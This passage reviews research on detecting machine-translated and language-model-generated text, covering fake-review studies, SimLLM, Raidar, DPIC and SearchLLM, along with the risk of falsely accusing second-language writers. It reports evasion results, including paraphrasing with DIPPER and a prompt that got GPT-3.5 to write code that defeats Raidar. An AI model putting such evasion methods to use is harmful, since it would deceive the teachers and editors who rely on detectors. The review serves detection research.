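The new systems were also much larger, so better translation could explain some of the gap. This seems unlikely to be the main reason for single sentences, because Yemanberhan and colleagues found almost no relation between a translation's quality and this classifier's chance of detecting it. For longer passages the relation was strong, and the classifier missed better translations more often.

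Yemanberhan and colleagues did not test TSRT, but they note that it needs access to outside translators whenever it checks a text. It also needs those translators to behave consistently. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) repeatedly translated sentences back and forth between English and other languages. Some sentences soon stopped changing, while others alternated between a few close variants, much as "happy" became "pleased" and then "happy" again in 2019.

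Google Translate gave nearly the same output each time for the same input. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that picked its words partly at random in this test, produced many more distinct sentences. With such a translator, even machine text may change noticeably when translated again, which would make it harder to tell from human text by edit distance. Averaging over several round trips might help but would require more translations.

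## Text from language models, from GPT-2 to current systems

Echizen's group also studied text that language models generate rather than translate. In *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) tested whether people and software could spot fake reviews written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

Echizen's group further trained the smallest version of GPT-2 on real reviews from Amazon and Yelp. A second program discarded any output with the wrong sentiment (positive or negative). All the parts were publicly available, and the main worry was that an attacker would need little skill to combine them.

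Eighty volunteers saw sets of four reviews, one real and three fake, and picked the one they thought most likely to be real. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The volunteers were right 20.8% to 34.6% of the time, depending on the model and the website, with the highest figure for an older type of network. For GPT-2 with the extra training, they were right 25.9% of the time on Amazon reviews and 28.3% on Yelp reviews. They also rated its Amazon reviews as slightly more fluent than the real ones.

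Software did better, but not by enough to be much use to a review site. Adelani and colleagues tried three detectors. Grover is a neural network designed to catch fake news. GLTR checks whether each word is among the 10, 100 or 1,000 words that a language model ranks as most likely at that point. It was designed to help human readers, so the researchers fed the number of words in each group to a classifier. The third was OpenAI's own classifier, trained on GPT-2's output.

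The equal error rates were 40.7% for Grover, 38.5% for GLTR and 23.5% for OpenAI's detector. The best combination reached 22.5%, which would still mean wrongly flagging more than a fifth of genuine reviews. Grover's reported accuracy had been 92%, so it did much worse on this unfamiliar kind of text. A detector trained on these reviews might have done better, but the researchers left that for future work. They also didn't try the laboratory's own idiom or coherence features.

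### SimLLM: asking a model to proofread

After moving to NICT, Nguyen-Son returned to the idea of processing a text twice. *SimLLM* (Nguyen-Son, Dao and Zettsu, 2024) replaces the translator with a language model that proofreads the suspect sentence.

One of their examples is the human-written sentence "Forensic scientists were unable to say why she died." ChatGPT changes the ending to "unable to determine the cause of her death". When it proofreads a sentence it generated that already contains "determine the cause of her death", it changes nothing. This resembles the saturation that Nguyen-Son's team had found with Google Translate.

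SimLLM works in four steps:

1. One or more language models proofread the sentence.
2. The replies often include explanations, so the software keeps only the sentence most similar to the original. If nothing is similar enough, it assumes that the original needed no correction.
3. It sorts the proofread versions by similarity and attaches them to the original.
4. A classifier reads the combined text and decides whether the original came from a person or a machine.

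The classifier is RoBERTa, which is closely related to the BERT model in the 2021 translation detector. Its input includes the wording of both versions and their order, so the classifier can use much more than the amount of change between them.

The tests used 5,000 sentences from news articles and twelve language models. Results are ROC scores, which give the chance that a detector ranks a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. SimLLM averaged 0.889 over the twelve models, compared with 0.837 for the same classifier without proofreading. The gain ranged from almost nothing for Mixtral to 0.086 for ChatGPT. SimLLM took 34 seconds to process about 1,000 words, nearly all of it spent waiting for ChatGPT, while the plain classifier took 0.02 seconds.

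The "machine" sentences in this experiment were human sentences that a model had proofread. They averaged 25 words and shared about 92% of their words with the originals. This is a very strict form of parallel data, which explains why most older detectors did little better than guessing.

Nguyen-Son and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a score based on the average probability that a language model assigns to each word, which is usually higher for machine text. The score reached 0.921 on whole documents in an earlier study, where models had written the text themselves, but only 0.555 on the team's sentences. Length probably explains part of the gap, since an average over 25 words is noisy, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of length from that of light editing.

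### Other detectors that rewrite the text

Several other groups had the same idea at about the same time. Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Beat LLMs at Their Own Game*, asked ChatGPT to revise a text and flagged the text if the revision was similar enough to it. They measured similarity with a neural network that scores how well one text covers the meaning of the other. The method requires setting a threshold but not training a classifier. Its ROC score averaged 0.901 on six collections of answers and summaries, compared with 0.709 for the best other method that needed no training. With BLEU, the word-overlap measure from the 2019 back-translation detector, the average was only 0.773.

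In *Raidar*, Mao, Vondrick and colleagues (2024) counted the single-character changes that GPT-3.5 made when it rewrote a text. They also tried a method closer to back-translation, in which the model rewrote a text to have the opposite meaning and then reversed the meaning again. This method did worse than plain rewriting on all six of their datasets.

The most elaborate version is *DPIC* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2023), in which a language model generates a prompt that could have produced the suspect text, then generates a response to that prompt. A trained network compares this response with the suspect text. Because both texts respond to roughly the same request, differences in topic should matter less.

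The citations don't support the idea that these methods descend from back-translation. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues cite anything by Nguyen-Son or Echizen, and Mao and colleagues don't discuss their work. Even SimLLM cites none of Nguyen-Son's earlier papers. It names Zhu and colleagues and Mao and colleagues as the closest work.

The other groups therefore seem most likely to have found the general idea independently, about four years after the KDDI team. They all started from the observation that a language model changes its own kind of text less than other text, which anyone with access to ChatGPT could quickly make. Nguyen-Son knew his own earlier papers, so SimLLM probably draws on them.

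### SearchLLM: looking for the source

A language model's paraphrase is harder to detect because it keeps the content of a person's text. In *SearchLLM*, Nguyen-Son, Dao and Zettsu (2026) tried to find the original text on the web.

The software searches for a likely source and matches the source's sentences with those of the suspect text. If the two are almost identical, it labels the suspect text human. Otherwise it has a language model paraphrase the source. If the paraphrase is clearly closer to the suspect text than the source was, it labels the suspect text machine-made. When it finds no source, or the comparison is inconclusive, it passes the text to an ordinary detector.

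The main tests paired SearchLLM with several detectors, including Binoculars, which compares how predictable a text is to two related language models. On Wikipedia text that GPT-4o-mini had paraphrased, Binoculars alone scored 0.639, and adding SearchLLM raised this to 0.907. Searches that had to go through Google cost about half a cent per text.

However, the human texts in this test came from Wikipedia, so the search could often find an exact copy. Without the rule that labels near-exact copies as human, the score fell from 0.907 to 0.795. The rule would not help identify an unpublished student essay as human, because there is no copy online. It would also give the label "human" to an article that a student copied word for word, which is correct but not much help to a teacher.

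Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, had proposed searching for the machine's text instead. The company that runs a model would store everything the model generates and compare suspect texts with those records. This method works on text with no human source, but only the company can use it, and only for its own model.

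### Short and paraphrased text

The translation papers had already shown that short texts are hard to classify, but they hadn't examined output reworded to avoid detection.

Recent results on detecting short texts are encouraging, at least when a model wrote the text from scratch. Sun and colleagues (2026), in *D&R*, report ROC scores of 0.96 on long texts and 0.87 on short ones, where the best earlier method scored 0.14 lower. Binoculars with SearchLLM reached 0.897 on GPT-4 texts cut to ten words.

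Detecting paraphrased text is a different problem. The table gives ROC scores from the SearchLLM paper. DIPPER is a paraphrasing model that Krishna and colleagues built to test detectors.

| Texts to tell apart | Binoculars | With SearchLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Human articles and GPT-4 articles on a given topic | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Human articles and GPT-4o-mini paraphrases | 0.639 | 0.907 |
| Human articles and versions polished by GPT-4o-mini | 0.652 | 0.803 |
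| Human articles and paraphrases reworded again by DIPPER | 0.868 | 0.926 |
| The same, with DIPPER also rewording the human articles | 0.512 | 0.542 |

Binoculars identifies articles written by GPT-4 almost perfectly but does only somewhat better than chance on paraphrases. A second paraphrase by DIPPER made the machine text easier to detect, perhaps because DIPPER is an older model whose output has more obvious patterns.

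DPIC provides the strongest evidence here that detection can withstand rewording and back-translation. On news articles by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 3, its score stayed above 0.99 both after DIPPER had reworded them and after DeepL had translated them into Chinese and back. Yu and colleagues treat back-translation purely as a way to evade detection, which is how the plagiarist in the 2019 paper would have used it. But models wrote these articles, and rewording them is different from paraphrasing a person's article.

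An attacker who knows how the detector works can do more damage. Mao and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for Python code that another model would change heavily when rewriting it. Their detector's F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of machine texts caught, fell from 95 to 26. Flagging everything would score about 67 if half the texts were machine-made. Training the detector on other kinds of prompts, including a different attempt at evasion, brought the score back up to 89. This defence works as long as new attacks resemble the prompts used in training.

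### Unseen language models

SimLLM shares a weakness with the 2021 translation detector, which did worse than a plain BERT classifier whenever its training data lacked the translator and language in the test. Nguyen-Son and colleagues ran nine tests in which the training data left out the model that produced the test sentences. The plain classifier scored higher in seven, SimLLM scored higher in one by 0.004, and they tied in one. When the training data included that model, SimLLM scored higher in all nine. As with the translation detector, the likely reason is that a model may change another model's wording more than its own.

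DPIC has the strongest result suggesting that a detector can work on models it wasn't trained on. Yu and colleagues trained it only on ChatGPT's answers to questions, then tested it on news, stories and biomedical answers. It scored 0.963 on text from ChatGPT, 0.973 on GPT-4 and 0.988 on Claude 3. Claude comes from a different company, so this is fairly good evidence that text from different language models has common features that a detector can learn from one of them. Zhu and colleagues also found that they could detect text from three other models by having ChatGPT revise it, with scores of 0.79 or more.

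Mao and colleagues had more mixed results. When they left GPT-3.5 out of the training data, the F1 score fell only from 95 to 91 on code, but from 82 to 49 on abstracts of scientific papers.

SearchLLM needs a language model to write the new paraphrase, and in practice nobody knows which one the suspect used. With GPT-4o-mini writing it, SearchLLM and Binoculars together scored 0.81 to 0.85 on paraphrases by GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-3-mini and Phi-4. Using the model that had written each suspect paraphrase gave 0.79 to 0.91. Substituting GPT-4o-mini lowered the score by about 0.06 for GPT-4.1 and by less for the others, except Phi-4, where it raised the score slightly. Much of the performance here comes from the search for the source text, which doesn't depend on which model paraphrased it.

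These models are all well behind the leading ones of late 2026. In the more recent translation test, on GPT-5 and two rivals, the detection rate fell by nine points. Testing by model family would also help, since models from one developer tend to write alike. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) makes this possible with a collection of output from 11 models, and *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) uses that collection to leave out one family at a time.

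### False accusations

The translation papers reported accuracy or equal error rates, but a teacher or an editor needs to know how many machine-generated texts a detector catches when it almost never flags a human-written one.

The SearchLLM paper includes a stricter ROC score that counts only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of human texts. On GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases, Binoculars with SearchLLM drops from 0.907 to 0.419 by this measure, and Binoculars alone drops to 0.012. The combination scores 0.133 on polished text.

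These strict scores may be unreliable, because others in the paper can't be right. For articles by Llama 2, the paper gives Binoculars an ordinary score of 0.9999 and a strict score of 0.056. With a strict score that low, the ordinary score could be at most about 0.991, even if the detector made no mistakes at any looser threshold. The figures for paraphrases don't contradict each other, but they presumably came from the same calculation.

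Detectors may mistake the work of people writing in a second language for machine text. The 2017 book detector treated idioms and phrasal verbs as signs of a human author, and someone who learned English at school may well use fewer of both. Detectors based on word probabilities carry a similar risk, since a writer with a smaller vocabulary will tend to choose more predictable words. The researchers never measured this. Adelani and colleagues did separate native from non-native speakers, but as judges of reviews rather than as writers. Nguyen-Son and colleagues don't report error rates by the writer's first language for SimLLM or SearchLLM, so the high average scores don't show how often these detectors misclassify second-language writing.

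A correct detection can also lead to a false accusation. Suppose a Japanese researcher writes a paper in Japanese and has Google translate it into English. The detectors of 2017 to 2021 were designed to flag such text, and the flag would be correct by their definition because a machine produced the English wording. But the argument and evidence are still the researcher's, so a journal would be wrong to conclude from the label "machine-generated" that a machine made up the content.

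This problem is worse for SimLLM, because a person wrote each of its "machine" sentences before a model corrected it. If a non-native speaker asked ChatGPT to fix the grammar in an essay, flagging that essay would count as a successful detection. A teacher may want that in a language exam, but it would be unfair almost anywhere else.

One result in the SearchLLM paper suggests how badly detectors could misjudge translated human writing. Nguyen-Son and colleagues had DIPPER reword the human articles but not GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases, and still counted the articles as human. Binoculars scored 0.224, far below chance, which means it ranked the reworded human article as more machine-like than the GPT-4o-mini paraphrase about 78% of the time. DIPPER is a paraphraser, not translation software, so a direct test on translated human writing would be better evidence. SearchLLM raised the score to 0.612,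 but it would probably help the Japanese researcher less, since Nguyen-Son and colleagues say that it has trouble tracing sources in another language.
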